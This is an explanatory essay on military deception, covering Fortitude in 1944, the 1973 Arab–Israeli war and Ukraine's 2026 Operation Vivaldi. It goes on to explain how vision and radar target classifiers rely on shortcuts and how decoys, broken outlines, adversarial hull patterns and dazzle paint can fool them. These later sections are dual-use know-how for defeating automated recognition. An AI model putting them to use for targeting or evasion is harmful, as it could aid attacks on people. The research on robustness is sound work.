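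Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft* describes crews hanging out washing, flying flags and sending up smoke on dummy boats that floated on oil drums. But by 1944 few German reconnaissance aircraft got through to see them. HistoryNet likewise reports no sign that German intelligence, which was watching Allied shipping and ground forces, noticed Patton's earlier tour of Corsica, Malta and Cairo. Roger Hesketh, who served on the deception staff and later compared the plan with captured German records, gave the double agents most of the credit.

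The British and Americans could tell that the Germans were believing the story because they were reading enemy ciphers. According to *Fortitude South*, an account on the Federation of American Scientists website, German radio messages that the Allies decoded under the name Ultra confirmed that the agents' reports were influencing German thinking. In late May, Hitler told the Japanese ambassador that he expected diversions in several places, including Normandy, and then the main assault across the Strait of Dover. American codebreakers also read the ambassador's report of this conversation.

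The Normandy landings on 6 June contradicted the simple belief that the invasion would come at Calais, but the deception story could explain them because it had already described Normandy as a feint. This is the third column of the analyst's table in the last section, the hypothesis that fits whatever happens. The timing of Garbo's messages also helped. During the night of the landings, his British controllers let him send a genuine warning too late to do any harm, which improved his standing with the Germans. On 9 June he sent a long message pointing out that Patton's army had not moved, and concluded that the Normandy landing was a diversion.

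The German high command had by then begun to send reserves towards Normandy, among them the 1st SS Panzer Division, but it stopped them on 10 June. Most of the Fifteenth Army stayed near Calais until late July, waiting for an army that did not exist. FAS adds that Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports when he described his meetings with Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the high command.

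### How much did Fortitude cause?

In *D-Day Deception*, the historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues that the Allies could have won in Normandy without the deception, which many popular histories credit with saving the invasion. A historian's column on HistoryNet gives two of her reasons. Allied bombing had wrecked so much of the French transport network that the Fifteenth Army probably could not have reached Normandy in time, whatever its orders. The Germans had also expected the landing at Calais from the start, so Garbo at best strengthened a belief they already held.

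Bombed bridges and railways would have slowed an army that was trying to move, but they don't explain why the high command halted divisions already under orders, or why it kept most of an army waiting for seven weeks. Other German divisions reached Normandy from much further away, though slowly and with losses. The bombing did reduce the deception's value, because troops released on 10 June would still have arrived late and piecemeal.

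Barbier's point about German beliefs is harder to answer and raises a difficulty for Magruder's principle in general. The more closely a deception follows the principle, the more likely it is that the victim would have made the same mistake unaided, so a false story that exactly matches what the victim believes may change nothing. Such a story is most likely to matter when true evidence arrives that would otherwise correct the belief. The planted reports in the last section's worked example kept the first analyst on the wrong answer in this way.

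For Fortitude, that moment was the second week of June. Germany's dispositions before the landings are weak evidence of its effect, because the Germans had chosen most of them themselves. The halt on 10 June is better evidence, although the timing alone does not prove that Garbo's message caused it. Staff officers who feared a second landing had other reasons for caution, including their own inflated count of the divisions left in England, though that count relied heavily on the same agents. The most defensible claim is that Fortitude prolonged, by an unknown number of days, a mistake the Germans would have made anyway.

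### The Arab–Israeli war of 1973

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack on 6 October 1973, although Israeli intelligence had watched both armies mass at the front for days. The Israelis had built most of the false story themselves. Their military intelligence staff believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep into Israel and neutralise its air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis came to call this theory the Conception.

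The theory rested on good secret reports about what President Sadat's government thought it needed, and for some time it was right. But in the autumn of 1972 Sadat changed his mind and chose a limited war. His troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a narrow strip under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side, which made deep strikes on Israeli airfields unnecessary. Israel's analysts kept waiting for Egypt to get weapons that the new plan did not require.

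Egypt also used repeated mobilizations to condition Israel to false alarms. Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, later said that his army had called up reservists 22 times in 1973 before the real attack. That spring, Israel had responded to one period of tension with a costly alert, and no war followed. General Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had judged war unlikely, and the outcome strengthened both his reputation and his theory.

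At the start of October Egypt began another large exercise, which gave the Israelis an innocent explanation for the bridging equipment and artillery at the canal. They thought the Syrian tanks near the border could be a precaution against another Israeli attack, because Israeli pilots had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in September. When the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of both countries, Israeli analysts were puzzled but did not abandon the theory. In the first days of October Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's southern command, wrote that the exercise might be a cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the assessment on. As late as 5 October, military intelligence reported that Egypt's positions along the canal looked offensive but still called war unlikely, because it saw no change in how Egypt judged the balance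 of forces.

Egypt's exercise offered an innocent explanation for each sighting, but analysts who did not hold the Conception might well have asked why this exercise was so much larger than the others. The official Israeli inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed stubborn adherence to the Conception and Zeira's assurance that he could give ample warning. The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph has since argued that Zeira let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were working when he had not activated them. If so, ministers and generals were calm partly because Zeira misinformed them, and an explanation based only on preconceptions understates his responsibility.

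### Operation Vivaldi, 2026

In 2026 Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps fought an offensive near Lyman, in the north of Donetsk region, and kept it out of the news until September. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, confirmed the operation on 15 September under the name Vivaldi, according to Kyiv Independent's *Through the fog of war, Ukraine reveals 'Operation Vivaldi' counterattack near Lyman* (2026), and the corps later announced its results in four "seasons". Accounts of when it began differ. In *Operation Vivaldi* (2026), the British historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman puts the preparations in March and serious fighting in late spring. The corps spokesman, Oleksandr Borodin, said it began in May, according to Fakti.bg's *Russian claims and fantasies about Ukrainian defeats helped Operation Vivaldi*.

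Evidence from outside the corps supports the general result. On 8 September the French analyst Clément Molin estimated from satellite images and geolocated evidence that Ukraine had probably freed more than 200 square kilometres, well above the figures the corps announced a week later. Analysts at Critical Threats, an American research project, also concluded that the offensive had gradually removed the Russian salient north of Lyman, according to the Czech report *Vzdávali se po celých skupinách, i s důstojníky a dronovými piloty* (Centrum.cz, 2026).

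The exact figures come only from the victors. By mid-October the corps claimed 277 square kilometres. Centrum.cz's *Staré sovětské BTR plné výbušnin a roboty v ruském týlu* urges caution about that total, because the later tallies no longer distinguish between land retaken from Russian occupation and land cleared of infiltrators. In *Third Army Corps completes Operation "Vivaldi"*, the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET relays Biletskyi's claim of more than 8,000 Russians killed and wounded.

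Ukrainian officers describe two deceptions. The better supported one was to let the Russian command keep believing its own reports of success. In early September Vladimir Putin announced the capture of Sviatohirsk, a town well behind the Ukrainian lines, and Biletskyi answered with a video he had filmed there. In an interview that Censor.NET reported as *Meticulous planning and exemplary coordination between units were key factors in success*, Yurii Butusov, a Ukrainian drone commander from another corps, said that "the enemy misinformed itself". Russian channels claimed that Lyman was about to be taken, and the 3rd Corps issued no denials. Borodin says that Russian officers at several levels refused to admit defeats, so decision-makers had lost touch with the front.

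The corps also kept information out of its own side's records. Вільне Радіо's interview with a company commander, *Операція “Вівальді” на Донеччині*, noted that DeepState, a widely used Ukrainian map of the front, had deliberately held back updates, and that some gains did not appear at once even in the Delta system. The commander said he had learned only a month earlier that his company was already taking part. In the terms of Jones's dilemma, the corps was closing channels. Davlikanova (2026), in *A Time to Reap*, describes how electronic-warfare and air-defence teams worked to close another by suppressing Russian reconnaissance drones to hide the direction of attack.

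Some of the support for this account comes from Russians. On 6 September the military blogger Anatoly Radov complained that "our command is trying not to notice" a counteroffensive already two and a half months old (the Kyiv Independent's translation). After the third season, other bloggers blamed a habit of "beautiful reports", in which officers exaggerate success and hide trouble from their superiors. ТСН's *Операція «Вівальді» спричинила «бунт» серед російських воєнкорів*, a Ukrainian news report, relays the view of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that such reports make it harder to move reserves in time.

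The bloggers have their own quarrels with the generals, and their complaints show that false reports circulated but not what the general staff believed. The complaints also show that the silence was no longer complete by early September, so anyone in Moscow who read them could have learned of the offensive. This case resembles Israel in 1973 more than Normandy because the victim produced most of the false picture and the attacker protected it. Freedman also thinks that Russian self-deception strengthened the effect of Ukrainian deception.

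The other claim is that the corps used a feint. In a statement that appears in English in Revishvili's *Operation Vivaldi, First-hand Insights* (2026), Biletskyi said the corps had convinced the Russians that the main blow would fall between Shandryholove and Zelena Dolyna. He said they spent their reserves on counterattacks there while the real attack took Nove, a stronghold on high ground. UNITED24 Media, a pro-Ukrainian outlet, repeats the story in *Operation Vivaldi, Phase Three*, under a headline about a bluff.

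This may be true, but the sequence of events allows a simpler explanation. The corps announced the capture of Shandryholove on 20 September, eight days before it announced Nove. Troops who have just lost a village often counterattack to retake it, whether or not they expect the main blow there. The corps's gains in the fourth season also included Zelena Dolyna, so by October the supposedly false direction was a real one. To establish the feint, a historian would need Russian orders or testimony from Russian commanders showing what they expected before committing their reserves.

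Force would also explain much of the success. The Institute for the Study of War credits battlefield preparation, medium-range strikes and drone superiority. Centrum.cz reports 36,000 drone strike missions against fuel dumps, command posts and crossings in the first phase alone. The commentator Mikhail Pavliv (2026), in *Под музыку «Вивальди»*, dismisses the whole affair as a publicity offensive. The outside evidence of lost ground weighs against this, though Freedman allows that the staged announcements may have been partly for the sake of morale. RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Quiet Counteroffensive* (2026), a later reconstruction, relies on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, so it is not an independent check on their claims.

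### What the record can and cannot test

Historians learn mainly about deceptions that worked. Planners are proud of their successes, the battles involved are often famous, and after a total defeat the enemy's archives may be captured. The records of a failed deception often go unread, and a deception the enemy never noticed leaves no trace on the enemy's side. Hindsight also distorts the record, because anyone who knows that a victim believed a story can usually find some earlier belief that it fitted.

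A hypothetical example shows how far these two effects could mislead. Suppose that deceivers attempt 200 deceptions, that 100 of them fit what the victim expects, and that half succeed whether or not they fit. If historians record 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they know of 80 successes and 10 failures. The apparent success rate is then 89%, while the true rate is 50%.

Now suppose that the historians, looking back, wrongly decide that 24 of the 40 recorded successes that did not fit the victim's expectations had fitted them after all. The record becomes:

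| How historians describe the case | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted the victim's expectations | 64 | 5 | 93% |
| Did not fit | 16 | 5 | 76% |

In this record, 77% of the cases exploited preconceptions, and doing so appears to raise the chance of success by 17 points. Whaley's figures were 79% for preconceptions and 91% for success. The resemblance doesn't prove anything about his cases, since different inputs would give different results, and the true success rate of wartime deception may well be high. But a collection of known cases could look like his even if Magruder's principle were false.

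The failure of Operation Starkey shows how easily a target's expectations can be used to explain either outcome of a deception. In the late summer of 1943 the Allies staged a sham invasion aimed at Boulogne, on the stretch of coast where the Germans most expected a landing. The Germans hardly reacted, and over those months they moved divisions out of France. The natural explanation is that they did not think the Allies were ready to invade that year, so the story clashed with their expectations about when an invasion would come. If they had rushed troops to Boulogne, historians could have written just as easily that the story matched their expectations about where it would come.

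A fair test would use documents written before the outcome to establish what the victim expected, and it would include deceptions that failed. The decoded messages include such documents for 1944, as do the Israeli assessments for 1973. For Vivaldi, they would be in Russian military files.

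## How a classifier decides and which cues it comes to rely on

A deceiver needs to know what an analyst already expects, or which cues a classifier relies on. The classifier's designers often don't know which cues those are, because training sets the weights. Researchers find out mainly by removing a cue and measuring how much accuracy drops. In tests on radar images of military vehicles, classifiers kept much of their accuracy even after researchers removed the vehicle from the images.

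### How a cue gains weight

Suppose that a classifier checks patches of a drone image for military vehicles using three cues: heat, a vehicle-like outline, and tracks in the soil. Each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. As with the earlier toy classifier, the logistic formula converts the sum z into a score. The training program starts with every weight at zero and corrects the weights after each labelled image:

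new weight = old weight + rate × (correct label − score) × cue

The correct label is 1 for a vehicle and 0 for anything else, and the rate controls the size of each correction. Engineers use small rates, but a rate of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. If the first image shows a vehicle with all three cues, the score is 0.5 and the error is 0.5, so the constant and each weight rise to 0.5. The rule treats the heat, which comes from the vehicle, the same as the tracks, which are marks on the ground beside it. If the next image shows an empty field with tractor ruts, z is 1 and the score is 0.73, so the weight on tracks falls by 0.73 to −0.23. The weights on heat and outline stay at 0.5 because neither cue was in the image.

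Tracks therefore lose weight only if the training set shows them without a vehicle. After many images, the program might arrive at this formula:

z = −3 + 3 × heat + 2 × outline + 0.5 × tracks

Suppose the engineers had photographed every vehicle on soft ground and every empty scene on undisturbed ground. Tracks would then separate the two classes perfectly, and the program might have arrived at the formula −3 + 2 × heat + 1.5 × outline + 2 × tracks.

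| Object | Cues present | Score if tracks weigh 0.5 | Score if tracks weigh 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a field | Heat, outline, tracks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Heated dummy without tracks | Heat, outline | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Vehicle in a field, outline broken up | Heat, tracks | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Vehicle on a paved road | Heat, outline | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Heated dummy beside faked tracks | Heat, outline, tracks | 0.92 | 0.92 |

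With the small weight on tracks and a threshold of 0.7, the classifier reports the dummy and misses the vehicle whose crew has broken up its outline. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude the dummy, but it would also exclude every real vehicle on a paved road, because those vehicles show the same cues as the dummy. No other choice of weights would separate them, so the engineers would have to add a fourth cue.

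With the large weight on tracks, the classifier happens to get both of these cases right. But it misses vehicles on roads, and a deceiver who knew the weights could fool it by dragging something heavy past the dummy. The engineers would not discover these weaknesses by testing on images taken in the same way as the training images, because both versions give 0.92 to a vehicle and 0.05 to an empty field in those images.

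### Shortcuts in real networks

The large weight on tracks is a shortcut. Robert Geirhos and colleagues described the general pattern in *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (2020), where a network relies on the easiest cue that separates the classes. For example, a network meant to tell cows from camels may rely on grass and sand. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, point out that backgrounds easily become shortcuts because they tend to have simple features and often fill most of the picture.

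A shortcut can also be almost invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one of 22 settings of JPEG compression, which shrinks image files. They then varied the share of photographs compressed with their class's setting. As this share rose, networks trained on the photographs became better at telling the settings apart. Once the link between class and setting was strong, the networks' accuracy fell on ordinary photographs but rose on test photographs compressed with their class's setting. A designer who tested only on the latter would have thought the networks were improving.

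Ordinary collections of pictures contain weaker links of this kind that nobody planted. In a huge set of captioned web pictures, Stojnić and colleagues found that photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. If most of an army's pictures of enemy tanks came from one model of drone and most of its pictures of empty fields from another, a classifier could learn to recognise the camera, and people looking at the pictures would probably not notice.

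### Radar images with the vehicle removed

The best-documented military shortcut involves radar. An aircraft with a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses as it flies and combines the echoes into an image of the ground, even at night or through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, and the grass or soil around it appears as a speckled pattern called clutter. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition programs mainly on MSTAR, a public American set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles. Networks now score about 99% on its standard test.

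Some of that score comes from the clutter, the radar return from the grass around each vehicle. R. Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that this clutter was the same in the training and test images, and the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) lists this among MSTAR's major deficiencies. When C. Belloni and colleagues later removed the clutter from the images they gave to a trained classifier, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. When they removed the vehicle instead, it fell to 27%.

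*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of a network's score that came from clutter, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In an invented example, the score for the correct vehicle is 0 with nothing visible, 6 with the vehicle alone, 3 with the clutter alone and 8 with both. The clutter raises the score by 3 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added after the vehicle. Its contribution is the average, 2.5 out of 8, or 31%.

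Li and colleagues divided each MSTAR image into vehicle, shadow and clutter (the surrounding ground) and measured how much each contributed to a network's decisions. Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks. The network that relied most on clutter also had the highest test accuracy, 98%, so an engineer choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger collection meant to replace MSTAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested whether the newer data and newer networks avoid the problem. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small, a network already trained on photographs, separately on different versions of the same images. One version was the whole image. In another, a black square covered the vehicle, and in a third, everything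 outside that square was black. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a test, so it gave no clue to the vehicle's size. Each figure below is an average of three training runs.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Only the vehicle shown | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
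| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the black square was about 29 metres wide, far larger than any of the vehicles, and left a frame of ground less than 5 metres wide at the edge of the image. From this frame alone, the network identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centred, so Shaya also trained a network on the position of the square alone. It scored 5.2%, so position accounts for little of the 63.3%.

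These figures measure how much information the surroundings contain, but they don't directly show how much of it a network uses when it sees the whole image, because Shaya trained a new network for each version. Belloni's experiment on a trained classifier is better evidence of that. The standard ATRNet-STAR test also splits the images at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, and Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. Some of the 63.3% may therefore come from recognising particular patches of ground.

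Earlier training on radar images didn't make a network rely less on the vehicle's surroundings. SARATR-X was first trained on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in. It matched ConvNeXt on whole images from both collections. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored higher than ConvNeXt, 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden terrain teaches a network to model terrain, but did not test this.

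### When the scene changes

For the new-scenes test, the network trained on images of sandstone and bare soil, then labelled vehicles in urban, factory and woodland scenes. Its accuracy was 96.8% on unseen images from the training scenes but 22.8% in the new scenes. Showing it only the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, with gains in all three, so the background that had helped in the training scenes was now a hindrance. SARATR-X did worse, with 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on the vehicle alone.

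The background explains only part of the collapse, however, since hiding it recovered 8 of the 74 lost points. Liu and colleagues describe how nearby objects in factories and woods can shade part of a vehicle or mix their echoes with its own, so the vehicle's signature changes too. The 8 points may understate the effect of the background, because about two thirds of the visible area was still ground. The visible square was 80 pixels wide, and a typical vehicle's box was 45 pixels wide.

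Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, although its code is public. It uses one main network and one radar-trained network, each trained in one way. The newer collection contains cars, buses and trucks, and the results may differ for armoured vehicles. Nobody in these tests was trying to mislead the network. The tests suggest that an undisguised vehicle may be mislabelled on unfamiliar ground, but a deceiver would also want to know which wrong label it will receive.

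### Gaps in the reference library

Another of Shaya's experiments gives a partial answer. A vehicle's radar image changes with the depression angle, the angle at which the radar points down at the ground. With the amount of training data held fixed, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help.

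Real reference libraries usually have images of most vehicles at most angles. To imitate this, Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of ten others at only one, then tested it at the angle missing for those ten. Shaya repeated this with a different ten each time, so that every type was left out once. The table compares results for the left-out types with those from the earlier case, in which no type had images at the test angle.

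| Training angle of the missing types → test angle | Correct when no type has images at the test angle | Correct when only these ten lack them | Assigned to one of the other 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Filling most of the library made the network worse at recognising the vehicles it still lacked. At 60°, where the gap was largest, it labelled nearly nine in ten images of a missing vehicle as one of the 30 types that the library covered at that angle. Those types made up 98% of its wrong answers about missing vehicles, against 77% if it had guessed at random. Every training image taken at 60° showed one of the 30 types, so the general look of a 60° image had become a cue for them. The network identified the 30 types themselves correctly 69% of the time, so a user could easily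 think it competent at that angle.

Like an analyst who sees what they expect, the network interprets an ambiguous image as something familiar, and for both, what is familiar depends on which examples happened to come before. In terms of the earlier worked example on analysts, training gave the network something like starting odds that favour the 30 types whenever an image looks like a 60° image.

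But the network's odds depend on how the image looks, while an analyst's depend on beliefs about the enemy. A deceiver can strengthen an analyst's expectation with planted evidence but cannot change a network's fixed weights by showing it more images, so the deceiver has to find a gap that already exists in the network's training. The defender can also fix the network more easily, since new training images from the missing angle should close the gap. The experiments on analysts found no equally simple way to correct their expectations.

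An analyst who knows that the library is incomplete can also allow for it. Shaya proposes that the system do the same by referring an image to an analyst whenever a candidate vehicle has no reference images near the radar's angle, which the operators know. Nobody has tested this rule, and its effect depends on which vehicles count as candidates. If every vehicle in the library counts, and ten types have no reference images near that angle, the system would refer every image taken at that angle. If only vehicles with high scores count, the rule may overlook those ten types, because the missing images have already lowered their scores.

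### Texture, shape and newer vision models

Radar clutter is mostly texture, and for several years many researchers believed that image classifiers generally relied on texture more than shape. The idea comes from an experiment that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface pattern of clocks. People mostly identified these images by shape, while convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual kind of image classifier, mostly identified them by texture. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reports that when Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures with randomised textures, the networks relied more on shape and performed better on degraded images.

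*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original experiment. The false texture covered the background as well as the object, so the networks received more texture than shape. The borrowed textures also carried colours and bits of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

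Their own test weakened one kind of cue at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them, and reduced texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping the edges. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the pictures into 16 classes. The figures give accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the untouched ones.

| Observer | Shuffled in a 3×3 grid | Shuffled in a 6×6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
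|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 (a CNN), basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The performance of the CNN with basic training dropped most when the finer shuffle broke up small parts of the object's shape, and modern training removed much of this weakness. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people. The comparison may favour the networks a little, since Burgert and colleagues mostly chose pictures that one ResNet-50 had labelled with the most confidence, and people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

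The two experiments correspond to different methods of deception. Smoothing away texture is a form of hiding, while a tank under a cover that looks like something else has the shape of one thing and the surface of another, much like Geirhos's pictures. Burgert and colleagues show that a classifier can manage without texture, but not which cue it relies on when shape and texture disagree.

Recent work mostly supports the view that newer models use shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested how well transformers, the networks that have replaced CNNs in many systems, separate an object from its background. Several did so equally well when the textures were random. But this ability doesn't make them see as people do. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes pictures altered so heavily that their texture disappears, although the CNN used to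 make them still labels them correctly. A transformer that relies more on shape should have used the surviving edges better than a second CNN, but it kept 8 to 11 points less of its normal accuracy.

The cues a classifier relies on also vary with the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same CNN on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite pictures, and texture mattered most for the aerial and satellite pictures. Their classes included fields and residential areas, which are partly defined by texture, so the result may not apply to single vehicles seen from above.

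A model that relies on an object's shape can still use the background. Roder and Schweighofer tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto scenes of water or land. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and scene, CLIP was right only 31.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It did much better on dogs in unusual places, scoring 80% to 92% on the worst combination. Low accuracy on unusual backgrounds isn't always caused by the background, as *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out, because a model may confuse similar classes. But CLIP's overall accuracy on Waterbirds was 60%, so the very low score on one combination suggests that the scene was influencing its answers.

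### Training the background out

One remedy is to hide the background during training and use. Shaya's version gained 8 points in new scenes and lost 3.5 in familiar ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off on MSTAR in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*. A standard filter that keeps only the pixels that stand out from their surroundings raised a small network's accuracy from 69.1% to 85.3% on grassland it hadn't seen, but lowered it from 98.1% to 94.9% on the standard test. The filter also removed the vehicles' shadows, which carry information about shape.

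Li and colleagues avoided this drawback with HDANet, a network that learns to mark out the vehicle and name it at the same time. It was 94.8% accurate on unfamiliar grassland and 99.6% accurate on the standard MSTAR test. But the unfamiliar scenes were still flat grassland, with only three vehicle types. When Liu and colleagues tested HDANet on ATRNet-STAR's harder change of scene, its accuracy was 33.6%, the best of the ten networks they compared.

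Other researchers add attention modules, which give some parts of an image more weight and others less. Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, added three kinds to the same network and raised its accuracy on MSTAR by between 0.04 and 0.40 points. Their heat maps showed more attention to the vehicle, though some remained on the ground. Li and colleagues found that one of the same modules sometimes emphasised clutter. The accuracy figures cannot settle this disagreement, because MSTAR's standard test rewards a network for using the background.

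Roder and Schweighofer broke the link between object and background in the training pictures. Their program, AutoBackSwap, cuts out each object, fills the hole in the background and pastes the object onto backgrounds from other pictures. They tested it on artificial images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks. Each type of vehicle appeared in certain surroundings during training and in different ones during testing. Background swapping raised accuracy from 37.9% with ordinary training to 95.3%, where chance was 25%. On the worst combination of vehicle and surroundings, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%.

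These are the largest gains of any remedy here, and the method needed only a few hundred images on which people had roughly marked the object. But the test suited the method well, because computer-made cars look the same when their surroundings change. In radar images, trees and buildings alter the echo of the vehicle itself, and a vehicle cut from an image of bare soil doesn't show those changes. Shaya lists pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds as future work. Stojnić and colleagues used a simpler method to make networks much less sensitive to traces of the camera, which was to randomly change colours, blur pictures and turn some grey during training.

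### Refusing to label unfamiliar objects

A classifier that ignored the background would still have to assign one of its fixed labels to a type of vehicle it had never seen. Open-set recognition, one of the approaches in the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), lets the classifier reject the input as unknown.

The obvious method is to reject any image whose best score is low, but scores are a poor guide to familiarity. A classifier with several labels gives each one a raw value and converts these into scores that add up to 1, usually by the softmax formula:

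score of a label = e^(its raw value) / sum of e^(raw value) over all labels

Suppose a familiar tank produces raw values of 9, 6 and 5 for "tank", "truck" and "bulldozer", while an unfamiliar object matches all three classes poorly and produces 1, −2 and −3. The score for "tank" is 0.94 in both cases. The formula depends only on the differences between the raw values, so the score does not reflect the large drop in all three.

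*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) shows the problem on real radar images. A network learned to recognize five of MSTAR's vehicles and was then tested on the other five as unknowns. How well its scores separated the two groups depended heavily on which vehicles were left out of training. A method that works against one set of unfamiliar vehicles may therefore fail against another, and a defender cannot know in advance which unfamiliar object the enemy will present.

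Safaei and VS (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, built a component that can be attached to an existing recognition network. It outperformed many earlier open-set methods on a military dataset and on ordinary small photographs. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) reports precise rejection of unknown MSTAR vehicles. Such results may be too favourable because the ground in MSTAR differs from one vehicle type to another, so a network could reject an unknown vehicle partly because the ground around it is unfamiliar.

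*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) tested how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs, including vehicles left out of training, random noise and handwritten digits. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector 100%. As the network received more examples of each known vehicle, it became considerably better at detecting the left-out vehicles but hardly changed on the other inputs. More reference images therefore help in the case that matters most to an army, an unfamiliar vehicle that looks much like familiar ones.

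Rejection offers little protection against a good dummy. In the worked example, the heated dummy without tracks presents the same cues as a real vehicle on a paved road, so both would pass a familiarity test. Rejection could help more with detecting the vehicle with the broken outline, since heat and tracks without a vehicle's shape are an unusual combination. The system might then report an unknown object instead of nothing, and somebody could look again.

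## Decoys, paint and dummies aimed at machine vision

A deceiver can give a false object the cues a classifier uses, as with the heated dummy in the last section, or break up those cues on a real object, as with the disrupted outline. Russian forces have apparently tried both in Ukraine, and researchers have tested printed patterns on cars, models and photographs.

Breaking a cue is easier than supplying one, because the deceiver only has to push the score below the threshold rather than obtain one particular wrong answer. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested both aims on images of uncrewed boats, using a hull pattern in printable colours. The attacker had full access to the detector, the program that finds and labels objects in a picture. With the pattern, a small detector missed 6 of the 33 boats it had found without it, and a larger one missed 8 of 35. The pattern never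 made either detector label a boat as a fishing or leisure craft, which would have been more useful to an attacker.

With so few images, the small detector's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 34%. The patterns never changed a label, but that is little evidence of how well dummies would work, because a flat pattern has to overcome the shape of the boat underneath it, whereas a full-size dummy already has roughly the right shape.

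### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns began to circulate on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks with two designs, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The patterns covered most of each truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. Some of what looks black may be the standard dark green paint showing between areas of white.

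Ukraine was then attacking trucks on roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of its weapons was the American-made Hornet drone. Reportedly, an operator chooses an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then flies at it unaided. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article relaying a report in The Telegraph, says the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May.

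Outside experts have inferred what the paint is for. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that in this war, forest green and the letter Z painted on Russian vehicles would be obvious cues. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the classifier's training examples. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, also explains that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in the training pictures.

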